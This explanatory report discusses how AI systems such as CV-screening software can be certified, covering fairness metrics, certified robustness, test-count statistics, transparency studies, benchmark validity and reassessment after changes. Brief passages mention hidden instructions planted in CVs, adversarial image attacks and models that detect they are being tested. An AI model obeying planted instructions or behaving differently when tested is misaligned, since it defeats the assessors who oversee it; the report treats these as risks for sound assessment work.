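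**Processes**, such as the vendor's procedure for handling a complaint from a rejected candidate, are evidence of what people will do when something goes wrong. An assessor can follow a past complaint through the records and interview the staff who dealt with it. Otherwise, the applicant could present a procedure that it wrote just before the audit and that nobody follows. Fraunhofer's catalogue nevertheless allows a positive result before a system goes into operation, when the assessor can judge only whether the planned processes would be adequate. Poretschkin and colleagues add that an assessment during operation should check whether the processes exist and work.

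### What assessors need access to

An assessor can learn a good deal just by running the system. For example, some methods for explaining a skin-lesion diagnosis change parts of the image and record how the answer changes. Other methods need access to the model's internal structure, including its weights. Denzel and colleagues used one of these to generate an image of what most strongly makes the model answer "malignant". The images from a properly trained model and a badly configured one looked quite different, so such images could help an assessor spot a faulty model.

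An assessor with access to the training data can check whether it includes all relevant groups and whether it contains any of the test cases. Version records show whether the model under test is the one on sale. The ZHAW team's software keeps a history of the code, model parameters and data for this purpose. Once a system is in use, its logs show which inputs it receives and how often people override it.

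Many companies refuse to send their data to outsiders. The ZHAW team packaged its testing software to run on the applicant's own computers. This protects the data, but the assessor then has to make sure the applicant has not changed the model, the data or the results.

Assessors can do little with their access if they lack time and skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors of the most advanced AI companies generally have only a fraction of the developers' computing power, staff and specialised tools. It contrasts their assessments with certification in aviation and nuclear safety, which takes months.

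The ZHAW papers give no price or duration for a complete assessment, but they suggest what takes effort. The team identified 95 technical methods for assessing reliability and chose 50 to try, partly based on how much time and computing they need. In the skin-lesion example, the researchers simulated each level of disturbance 1,000 times for every test image, so 1,000 images would require a million runs per level. Forster and colleagues add that an assessment needs expertise in law, ethics and computer science, a combination few people have.

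Fraunhofer's catalogue has more than 160 pages. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) considers it the most comprehensive guideline available but cumbersome for practitioners, because a developer checking every measure that concerns data has to consult all six dimensions. Autischer and colleagues also found the catalogue cumbersome and time-consuming. In their second attempt, they assessed only two dimensions and ran out of time for others they had rated medium, although the catalogue requires an assessment of every dimension rated medium or high. Their result therefore cannot count as an assessment of the whole system.

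### Judging the remaining risk

No system meets every criterion perfectly, so someone has to decide which shortcomings are tolerable. Forster and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted method for combining different risks into one judgement, and the papers on the ZHAW scheme do not provide a formula. Fraunhofer's catalogue does have rules. The assessment classifies the risks that remain in each dimension as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, and then looks at all the dimensions together:

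- If any dimension rated medium or high has an unacceptable risk, the system is not trustworthy.
- If the remaining risks are negligible in all of these dimensions, it is trustworthy.
- If some risks are acceptable but not negligible, it can pass only if they are practically unavoidable because of a conflict between dimensions, and if the applicant justifies its priorities.

Poretschkin and colleagues use credit scoring to show how trustworthiness criteria can conflict. More information about customers usually makes predictions more accurate, but data protection and fairness are reasons to collect less. Experts may also be unable to interpret the most accurate model. A lender could still pass the assessment with a somewhat less accurate model that its staff can explain.

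Under these rules, an applicant fails for a moderate risk it could have removed, but not for an equally large one that results from a real conflict. This gives applicants a reason to present ordinary defects as trade-offs. Suppose the CV-screening vendor says its software can treat carers fairly only if it becomes less accurate. The assessor should ask for the results of the alternatives the vendor tried, since a different model or better data might have made the software both fair and accurate.

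### After the certificate

Poretschkin and colleagues describe two kinds of drift that can make a system stop meeting its criteria. In "model drift", the system changes because it goes on learning. In "concept drift", the world around it changes, for instance when job applicants start to write their CVs with chatbots and the features the software used to identify careful candidates are no longer reliable. The catalogue therefore has a risk area for such changes in nearly every dimension, and the applicant for the certificate has to plan how to detect and correct them.

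The ZHAW team automated part of this work with software that detects changes to the code or the data, retrains the model and repeats the tests. This is efficient for changes a developer makes, but someone still has to monitor the system in use, because concept drift can occur without any change to the code.

Under MISSION KI's rule, a result applies only to the version assessed, and it lapses if the intended purpose changes, outside conditions shift materially or the developer significantly modifies the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the AI Act combines an assessment before sale with monitoring afterwards and a review of "substantial modifications". Certificates for management systems are instead renewed on a fixed schedule. KPMG (2026) puts the recertification audit for ISO/IEC 42001 in the fourth year.

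A CV-screening vendor that retrains its software every month would have to decide each time whether the change was significant. The vendor saves the cost of a new assessment by calling the change minor, so a certifier checking that decision needs the version records and test results for every update.

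## Can trustworthiness be turned into criteria that can be tested?

Assessors can test specific claims about CV-screening software, for instance that it shortlists at least 80% of suitable candidates in every age group, but they cannot test its trustworthiness as such. People disagree about how much of trustworthiness such claims can capture. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that no testable number can express fairness or trustworthiness, because mathematical parameters cannot handle grey areas and uncertainty as human judgement can.

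### What a testable criterion needs

Suppose the owner of a certification scheme wants CV-screening software to treat carers fairly. Before an assessor could test this, the owner would have to settle four things:

| What the criterion needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A defined property | The software rejects suitable applicants who took a two-year career break no more often than other suitable applicants |
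| A measure that tracks the property | The difference between the two rejection rates |
| A threshold with a reason | At most two percentage points, provided the owner can explain why three would be too many |
| A method that two assessors would apply alike | Rules on where the test CVs come from, who judges which applicants are suitable, and which settings the software runs on |

Measurement researchers have names for some of these qualities. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a test has "construct validity" if it captures what it claims to measure, while "inter-rater reliability" is the consistency of the scoring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), drawing on work by Wallach and colleagues, adds that a loose idea such as fairness must first be given an explicit definition, because without one nobody can tell whether a test measures what it should.

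Tests of AI often lack these qualities. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the property they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of properties with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the property, and 16% used statistics to judge whether differences between models might be due to chance.

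The reviewers also disagreed with one another at times. When pairs of them assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were specialists with a written codebook, so a certifier should not assume that two assessors with a checklist will reach the same verdict.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares the legal rules in the European Union, China and the United States and finds that none of them sets a numerical threshold for acceptable risk either. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation.

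### Fairness: which errors should be equal?

COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, set off a dispute about what fairness means. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true, and that if one group reoffends more often than the other, software whose high-risk rating means the same for both must have unequal error rates.

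Her proof rests on an identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In CV screening, each term describes one group of applicants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of applicants who are suitable for the job.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the software rejects.
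- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it shortlists.

The identity follows from counting applicants. Suitable applicants on the shortlist make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share of the group who are on the shortlist but unsuitable, and dividing by 1 − p converts that to a share of all unsuitable applicants.

Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for each of two groups of 100 applicants. Half of group A is suitable, but only a fifth of group B.

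| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable applicants on the shortlist | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| PPV | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| FNR | 10/50 = 0.2 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| FPR | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The vendor cannot remove this difference without creating another. If it raised group B's FPR to 0.20 and left the FNR alone, group B's shortlist would contain 16 unsuitable applicants and 16 suitable ones, and its PPV would fall to 0.5. Shortlisting equal shares of both groups would distort the results even more, because to match group A, the software would have to shortlist 50 people from group B, at least 30 of them unsuitable.

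The conflict between the error rates disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software never shortlists anyone unsuitable. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

A certifier therefore has to choose a measure on grounds other than statistics, because fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". An employer may care most about PPV, because it does not want to waste interviews, while a suitable candidate cares about the FNR. Someone who blames past discrimination for the difference in base rates may want equal shares on the shortlist, which Chouldechova notes the law sometimes requires in hiring.

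A rule that compares shortlisting rates among equally qualified men and women in effect compares false negative rates. This is defensible in hiring because it protects the people the software could treat most unfairly. But it is still a value judgement, which readers cannot see if the software is certified only as "fair".

Someone also has to decide who counts as suitable. If the judgements in the test data come from managers who undervalued applicants with career breaks, software that repeats the managers' mistakes will get excellent scores for PPV, FNR and FPR.

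Forster and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted metrics for fairness. Chatham House adds that bias can only be reduced, not eliminated, and that the remaining bias is hard to quantify when the population keeps changing. These are good reasons not to issue a general certificate of fairness, but an assessor can still test a specific error rate for specific groups in a specific use.

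### Robustness: a guarantee with a radius

A robust system keeps working when its input changes slightly. An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering a photograph so little that people see no difference. Many defences have stopped the known attacks and then failed against new ones.

A score against known attacks is an empirical claim that already allows for some failures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) contrasts it with a "certified" claim, which covers every possible change to an input within a stated limit, so a single counterexample refutes it.

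Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee of this kind. Their method works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Give the most common answer as the result.

Let pA be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy and pB that of the runner-up. No change to the original image smaller than R can alter the result, where

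R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel by almost two-thirds of the full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 0.02 each, without affecting the result.

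The noise makes this possible. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one, so most of the votes don't change. The researchers' worst-case formula shows that a change of size 0.4 could reduce the top answer's share from 90% to about 68%. It would take a change of 0.64 to reduce it to 50%, where another answer might win.

In practice the system has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Providing the guarantee also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the version tuned for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a guarantee of at least that radius. For the version tuned for a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

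Unlike in the rest of the certification debate, "certified" here refers to a calculation about a single input. No assessor examines the vendor's system as a whole, and no certifier attests to anything. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users may read too much into the word and neglect other security measures.

A guarantee that an answer will not change does not make the answer correct. Software that gave every image the same answer would qualify for a guarantee on all of them, and an image that an attacker had already altered could also qualify. Cullen and colleagues add that the usual limits on pixel changes are unlikely to cover a rotated photograph, and that separate attacks can plant a hidden weakness during training or steal the model. The software that calculates the guarantee can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks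 (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier tools.

An assessor can use such a calculation as evidence, but must first check whether it covers the changes that attackers and accidents produce. It mostly does not for CV screening, because a CV consists of words. A distance between pixel values cannot measure the effect of an applicant pasting the job advertisement into the CV in white text.

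### How many clean tests are enough?

Most AI systems come without a mathematical guarantee, so assessors run tests and count the failures. A system that sometimes fails may still pass every test by luck. If the software fails on a share p of CVs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. An assessor who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

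| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| about 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| about 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the first three figures, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the last. A vendor whose software reads a million CVs a year could pass 30,000 tests and still mishandle up to 100 of those applicants. If one test failed, the assessor would need about 47,000 tests in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

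The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. An assessor who produces 30,000 CVs by changing the names on 300 originals has done little more than 300 tests. If the mix of test cases is unrepresentative, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests weighting each class of cases by how often it occurs in practice. If the software fails on 4% of scanned CVs and 1% of digital ones, a test set with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 2.5%. But if only a tenth of real CVs are scans, the failure rate in use is 1.3%. Weighting can't correct for classes of cases that nobody thought to include.

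Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests that try to make a model produce harmful answers. The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is probably below 0.57%. Kaur considers this useful evidence about common harms. Existing benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small to test for rare catastrophic harms, and below a certain rate no feasible benchmark would be large enough.

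Better tests can replace many ordinary ones. In Kaur's example, an attack has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. If the attack fails, that result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. This single attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would when the harm to be ruled out occurs once in 1,000 answers. But Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and an assessor would first have to measure the actual rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

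Kaur also requires that passing the test reflect a real safety property, not something the model learned in order to pass. Running more trials does not help establish this, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Transparency: does anyone understand the explanation?

Checking that an explanation exists is much easier than checking that it works. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, which sets out criteria for the CertifAIEd programme, mostly checks that explanations exist. Its evidence requirements include organisation charts, design specifications, user manuals, system logs and audit reports. To show that users know they are dealing with an AI system, an applicant can present a product specification, terms and conditions or a pop-up box, plus a mechanism for users to acknowledge the information. The absence of court cases about the product's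 transparency also counts as evidence.

Two assessors will nearly always agree on whether a manual or a pop-up box exists, so these criteria are reliable, but they measure understanding poorly because people routinely accept terms they have not read. The criteria mention interviews with clients "where relevant" but do not require a test of what users have understood. IEEE has published only the first of three levels of criteria in this document, so the more detailed levels may require more.

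A test of understanding requires people to use what they have learned. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study in which participants saw explanations of how an AI system scored applicants, then answered questions about new applicants. They had to say whether the score would go up or down if one feature increased, which single feature the applicant could change to get a score of 50, and whether a particular feature was the most important one for all applicants. Participants separately rated how easy the explanations were to understand. An assessor of CV-screening software could similarly ask recruiters whether a candidate would have ranked higher without a two-year gap, then run the altered CV through the software to check their answers.

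Asking users whether they are satisfied with explanations is no substitute for testing whether the explanations help them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages at which to claim American Social Security benefits. During practice, a third received useful explanations, a third received empty ones with no new information, and the rest received none. In a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones, although both groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. The evidence that useful explanations are better than none was weaker, because people who had seen them earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than those who had seen none, but their average error was not significantly smaller.

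*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites other research that found a similar discrepancy. How explainable people found a system was closely related to how much they trusted it, but only modestly related to how accurately they performed the task. A vendor can therefore pass a satisfaction survey with explanations that sound good.

Researchers can also calculate how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, without asking users. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score predicts how well people understand the model. They showed 200 people charts that a simulated AI had classified, with highlighting that was meant to show which part the AI had used. The highlighting was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new charts.

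Participants made worse predictions when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, so correctness matters. But even with perfectly correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. And some who predicted the answers well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A certifier that measures only the correctness of explanations would miss both problems.

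Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 128 (0.7%) included a study with people.

Chatham House objects that a broad standard for understandability would be hard to set because users differ in how much they can understand. A scheme can meet much of this objection by specifying the audience. For example, it might require that 80% of a random sample of recruiters correctly predict the software's reaction in at least eight cases out of ten. Candidates would need a separate test, and Forster and colleagues divide their transparency objectives among users, people affected by the system and experts. However, the results of Baer and colleagues suggest that many systems would fail a demanding threshold, and a certifier that depends on fees may prefer to check the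 manual instead of testing users.

### When a test measures something else

If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety. For safety properties such as bias and refusal of harmful requests, model rankings on benchmarks for the same property were often only weakly correlated, and some correlations were close to zero or negative.

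BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model with a prejudice about women might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Companies that release commercial models often report no other bias benchmark, so a company could improve its reported bias result with a model that reasons better but has the same prejudices.

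Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000, then compares the predictions across race and gender. A model may get a worse fairness score because it has learned more about real inequality. The scoring method matters too, since the use of another language model to grade answers predicted how similar two benchmarks were better than a shared intended subject did.

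Bias may consist of several largely unrelated properties, in which case weak correlations between the benchmarks are to be expected, and Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But this would be a problem for a certifier, because a good result on one bias benchmark would reveal little about the other kinds of bias.

A certifier can check a test before adopting it by applying it to a system with a known fault. For example, an assessor could build a version of the CV-screening software that marks applicants down for career breaks. If that version passes the fairness test, the scheme needs a different test.

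### What an overall score hides

Combining results into a single score, which buyers like, can hide a serious failure. CertifAIEd scores applicants from 1 to 5 based on an "aggregate" of lower-level goals, and 3 is usually enough to pass. Its goal on confidence in a system's behaviour has eight requirements. If a certifier simply averaged them, an applicant could get 4 on seven requirements and 1 on the requirement that the system correct itself when it misbehaves, and still pass with 3.6. To guard against this, IEEE also has assessors report whether there are critical findings on the mandatory requirements, and it may require a higher score for especially risky elements.

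An average over people can also hide poor results for a small group. Suppose the CV-screening software correctly reads 97% of CVs in the usual format but only 60% of those in a foreign format, which one applicant in twenty uses. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%.

Two measures can also conflict. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. A chatbot that refuses everything would get full marks for the first ability and none for the second, so its average score would be the same as that of a chatbot that is mediocre at both.

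A scheme can prevent this by setting a minimum for every criterion, as the Fraunhofer catalogue in effect does. However, each minimum adds a test that a good system could fail by chance. If a good system faces 20 independent tests and has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A scheme that sets more minimums therefore needs more accurate tests.

Publishing detailed results also helps, since buyers can look up the figures that concern them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that it is harder to find out what a benchmark measures when developers do not release results for individual questions. But vendors can train their systems on published questions, so a certifier would need new ones for the next applicant.

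### Criteria for one use at a time

Because no single threshold suits every system, scheme owners can set one for each use. Levy and Perl propose two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which the system has to work. Then a statistical test checks the system against that probability without access to its internal structure.

This leaves the value judgement to a body with the authority to make it. Competing vendors also face the same limit, whereas the Fraunhofer catalogue lets each applicant propose its own. But buyers can no longer compare certificates across uses, and Cihon and colleagues point out that customised criteria may take more resources to develop.

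The test that Levy and Perl recommend assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, and they acknowledge that this is not true of every system. It covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks.

### Process or outcome?

A scheme could require the vendor to choose a fairness measure, justify the choice, test every release on new CVs and act on the results, instead of limiting the gap between two groups. An assessor can check in the vendor's records whether the vendor has done this. Process criteria like these also suit areas such as complaints and human oversight, which depend on people. They get some support from Chatham House's own argument that ethical AI depends on the organisations that develop, govern and use the technology as well as on the technology itself.

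Vendors whose systems have very different gaps in error rates between groups could all meet the same process criteria. An outcome criterion would distinguish them if the measure is valid and the test is large enough. Where a valid measure exists, as it does for error rates in named groups, a certification scheme has little reason to rely on process criteria alone. It can at least require vendors to disclose the gap they measured so that buyers can apply their own threshold.

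### Tiers

A tiered certificate can show how strong the evidence is. A scheme might award its lowest tier for 300 tests without a failure, the next for 3,000 and the highest for 30,000. Buyers would then know whether the assessor had shown a failure rate below 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and a small vendor could begin with the cheapest tier. But buyers would no longer get a simple answer on whether a product is good enough, and a vendor could advertise its product as "certified" without naming the tier.

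CertifAIEd's three levels depend on how much harm the system could do. Higher levels sensibly bring more requirements, but a product certified at the "critical" level is not necessarily better than one at the "baseline" level. It may just be more dangerous when it fails, so buyers who mistake the levels for grades of quality will be misled.

### Structured safety arguments

When failures are too rare to count, a certifier can ask the applicant for a structured argument called a safety case. The applicant states a claim about the system, presents different kinds of evidence and explains why together they support the claim. Kaur points out that someone must then judge both how much each piece of evidence is worth and whether the combination justifies using the system. Calculations like the 3/n limit help with the first judgement.

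Combining evidence is risky when the pieces depend on one another. Suppose the CV-screening vendor has two filters to catch CVs with hidden instructions, and each filter misses 1% of them. If the filters fail independently, only one such CV in 10,000 gets past both. If they share a weakness, both may miss the same 1%. *R-BED* does not assume independence without evidence, so it places the combined failure rate anywhere between zero and the smaller of the two filters' rates. A cautious assessor would therefore assume a combined failure rate of 1%, which is 100 times the rate if the filters fail independently.

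A safety case can include evidence that does not fit any threshold, such as the system's design or how staff supervise it. But each safety case is specific to one system, so an employer cannot use two of them to rank competing products. Two competent assessors may also disagree about whether the argument in a safety case succeeds.

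## What does a passed test say about the system in use?

Suppose the CV-screening software passes a careful test against sound criteria. The test shows how one version handled a set of test CVs under particular settings, but the employer wants to know how the software will handle next year's applicants when its own recruiters use it. The result applies to that use only to the extent that it resembles the test conditions.

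### A tested model in an untested system

AI products often use a model that another company trained. The CV-screening vendor might send each CV to a general-purpose language model, with instructions on how to score it. The model's developer may have tested it at length, but not with the vendor's instructions, the employer's job descriptions or a recruiter who reads only the top ten names.

In July 2026, AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response lists the parts of a deployed agent other than the model, which include its instructions, the documents it can look up, its memory, its tools and permissions, and the points at which a human has to approve an action. For example, whether an agent succeeds in issuing an unauthorised refund depends on which payment tools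 it can use and up to what amount, and a test of the model alone would not reveal either. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assessment, but the point about refunds holds no matter who does the assessing.

A single setting can make a large difference to a test result. Many models let the customer choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on groups of simple tasks at two levels of effort. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, its score for solving a whole group without an error was 98% at high effort and 55% at low effort. A vendor could have its software certified at high effort and then sell it at low effort to save money, without changing the model.

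The surrounding system can also make up for a weak model. A model that misreads one date in twenty may do little harm if the software shows the original CV next to the extracted dates and recruiters check the dates against it. Testing only the model would then make the product look worse than it is.

General-purpose models pose a further problem for certifiers because they have no single intended use. The same model may rank CVs, write software and answer children's homework questions, so no set of test cases can represent "normal use". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that developers often do not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. AIUC suggests that model developers disclose test results and announce changes, and that each organisation that deploys the model assess its own configuration.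 A certifier could still certify a model for something specific, such as resistance to a named set of attacks. The CV-screening vendor's assessor could use that result as evidence but would still have to test the finished software.

### What should trigger a new assessment?

A certified product can change without its vendor doing anything. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their tasks, but before the final evaluation Google retired the model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A product that sent requests to the old model would have started using the new one with no change to its own code.

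AIUC proposes a list of "material changes" that should lead to reassessment. It covers changes to the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions and human oversight, as well as new groups of customers, new countries and new threats. AIUC generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests, provided that the organisation can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. For the CV-screening software, that could mean the following:

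| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| A new version of the underlying model | All tests of the software's behaviour |
| Permission to send rejection letters without a recruiter's approval | Tests for unauthorised actions, and the arrangements for human oversight |
| First use for surgeons' applications | Accuracy and fairness on surgeons' CVs |
| A newly discovered way to hide instructions in a CV | Security tests |

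The last row involves no change to the software, but new information can make an old assessment outdated. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a published report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The company said that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

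A list of triggers works best for changes with a clear date, but concept drift and changes in how people use a system are gradual. Recruiters who checked every rejection in the first month may have stopped by the sixth. Agents' behaviour is especially hard to predict because it can vary with the context, the available tools and the responses of other systems. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) therefore describes a static risk assessment as insufficient for agents.

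Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. They combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. Participants asked how often organisations should re-evaluate a system, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or after particular events. The report leaves these questions open, along with what should trigger a re-evaluation and when re-evaluations can stop. It shows what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often deployed systems deteriorate.

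Detecting deterioration requires a baseline (a record of how well the system worked at the start) and a threshold for how far the system may depart from it. Workshop participants were unsure whether organisations had set either. Monitoring also requires correct answers to compare with the system's output. Rao and colleagues report that these are often late, expensive or unavailable. An employer, for example, may need a year to find out whether the people it hired are any good.

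### A date, an annual audit or a test every quarter

Frequent checks limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose an update makes the CV-screening software mark down carers. If the update is equally likely to come at any time and the next outside check is certain to catch the fault, the fault will go unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between checks.

| Outside checks | Average delay | Applicants screened in the meantime |
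|---|---|---|
| None until a three-year certificate expires | 18 months | 180,000 |
| Once a year | 6 months | 60,000 |
| Every three months | 6 weeks | 15,000 |
| Every day | half a day | about 170 |

A certificate with only an expiry date is the cheapest option and suits products that hardly change. Surveillance audits add regular checks. AI CERTs, a provider of professional AI certificates, describes a scheme by the American safety-testing company UL in which certificates last three years and assessors visit annually. But assessors will find a fault in the software only if they test it, and audits of a management system may consist mainly of interviews and reviews of records.

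AIUC-1 combines an annual audit with quarterly tests. In the tests, outside experts check the agent for harmful answers, answers outside its intended scope, invented information, misuse of tools and any other high-risk output that the company has identified. The requirements also change, since AIUC describes the standard as "refreshed quarterly", according to Fin. Buyers therefore need to know which edition of the standard and which version of the agent a certificate refers to.

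Quarterly tests still leave gaps. If a company updates its agent every month, at least eight of the year's twelve versions may go on sale without an outside test. For these, AIUC-1 relies on the company to document which changes need formal approval and to test those changes internally before release. If the company classes a harmful change as minor, up to three months could pass before an outsider tests the result.

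Daily automated tests would shorten the delay further, but a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them. If the test cases were fixed, the vendor would also get to know them well enough to tune the software to them. Tests on real applications avoid this but require access to candidates' personal data. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that the cost and the risk to privacy discourage organisations from comprehensive monitoring.

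### Right once or right every time?

A model may answer a question correctly in the test and incorrectly the next day, even if nobody has changed anything, because most language models choose their words partly at random. To measure how much this matters, Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 136 groups of four similar tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They gave each task six times to each of 18 models.

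They used the results to calculate the chance that a model would solve all four tasks in a group four times each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. This is a strict standard. Suppose a model attempts each task six times and gets one of the 24 answers wrong. Four attempts chosen at random from the six for that task will avoid the error only a third of the time, so the model scores 33% for the group even though 96% of its answers were correct.

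The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Weaker models lost much more:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |

If a certifier set the pass mark at 90%, 12 of the 18 models would pass on single tries. Only GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on the stricter measure, and its margin of error extends below 90%. A pass mark therefore means little unless the certifier also states how many repeats and variations of each task the system must get right.

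On average, about half the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from tasks it got right only some of the time. These two kinds of error would affect job applicants differently. If the CV-screening software always misreads a certain layout, everyone who uses that layout is at a disadvantage with every employer that has the software. If it makes mistakes at random, two identical applications can get different scores. A test that runs each CV once may give the same overall result in both cases. Running each CV several times and taking the most common answer would reduce random mistakes, but not consistent ones.

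A model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its results on similar tasks. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group of four similar tasks, the mistakes were usually confined to one task. An assessor who tests the software on one two-column CV therefore learns less than expected about how it handles others. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task, while the other three tasks caused few errors. An employer who switches to a competitor's product might therefore get the same fault.

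These figures probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters more for scanned CVs than for text files. The results also don't show that people are more consistent, because human raters tried each task only once. They answered correctly 80% of the time overall and 91% of the time on the final set, which included only tasks that at least three of four raters had solved.

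How much consistency a certifier should demand depends on the use. Someone who gets a bad recipe from a chatbot can ask for another. An agent that must complete 20 steps in a row, each with an independent 97% chance of success, would finish only 54% of its jobs without a mistake. But a rule that allowed no errors would be too strict for most purposes, since even a system that is right 99% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one error in 16 independent attempts.

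### When the model recognises the test

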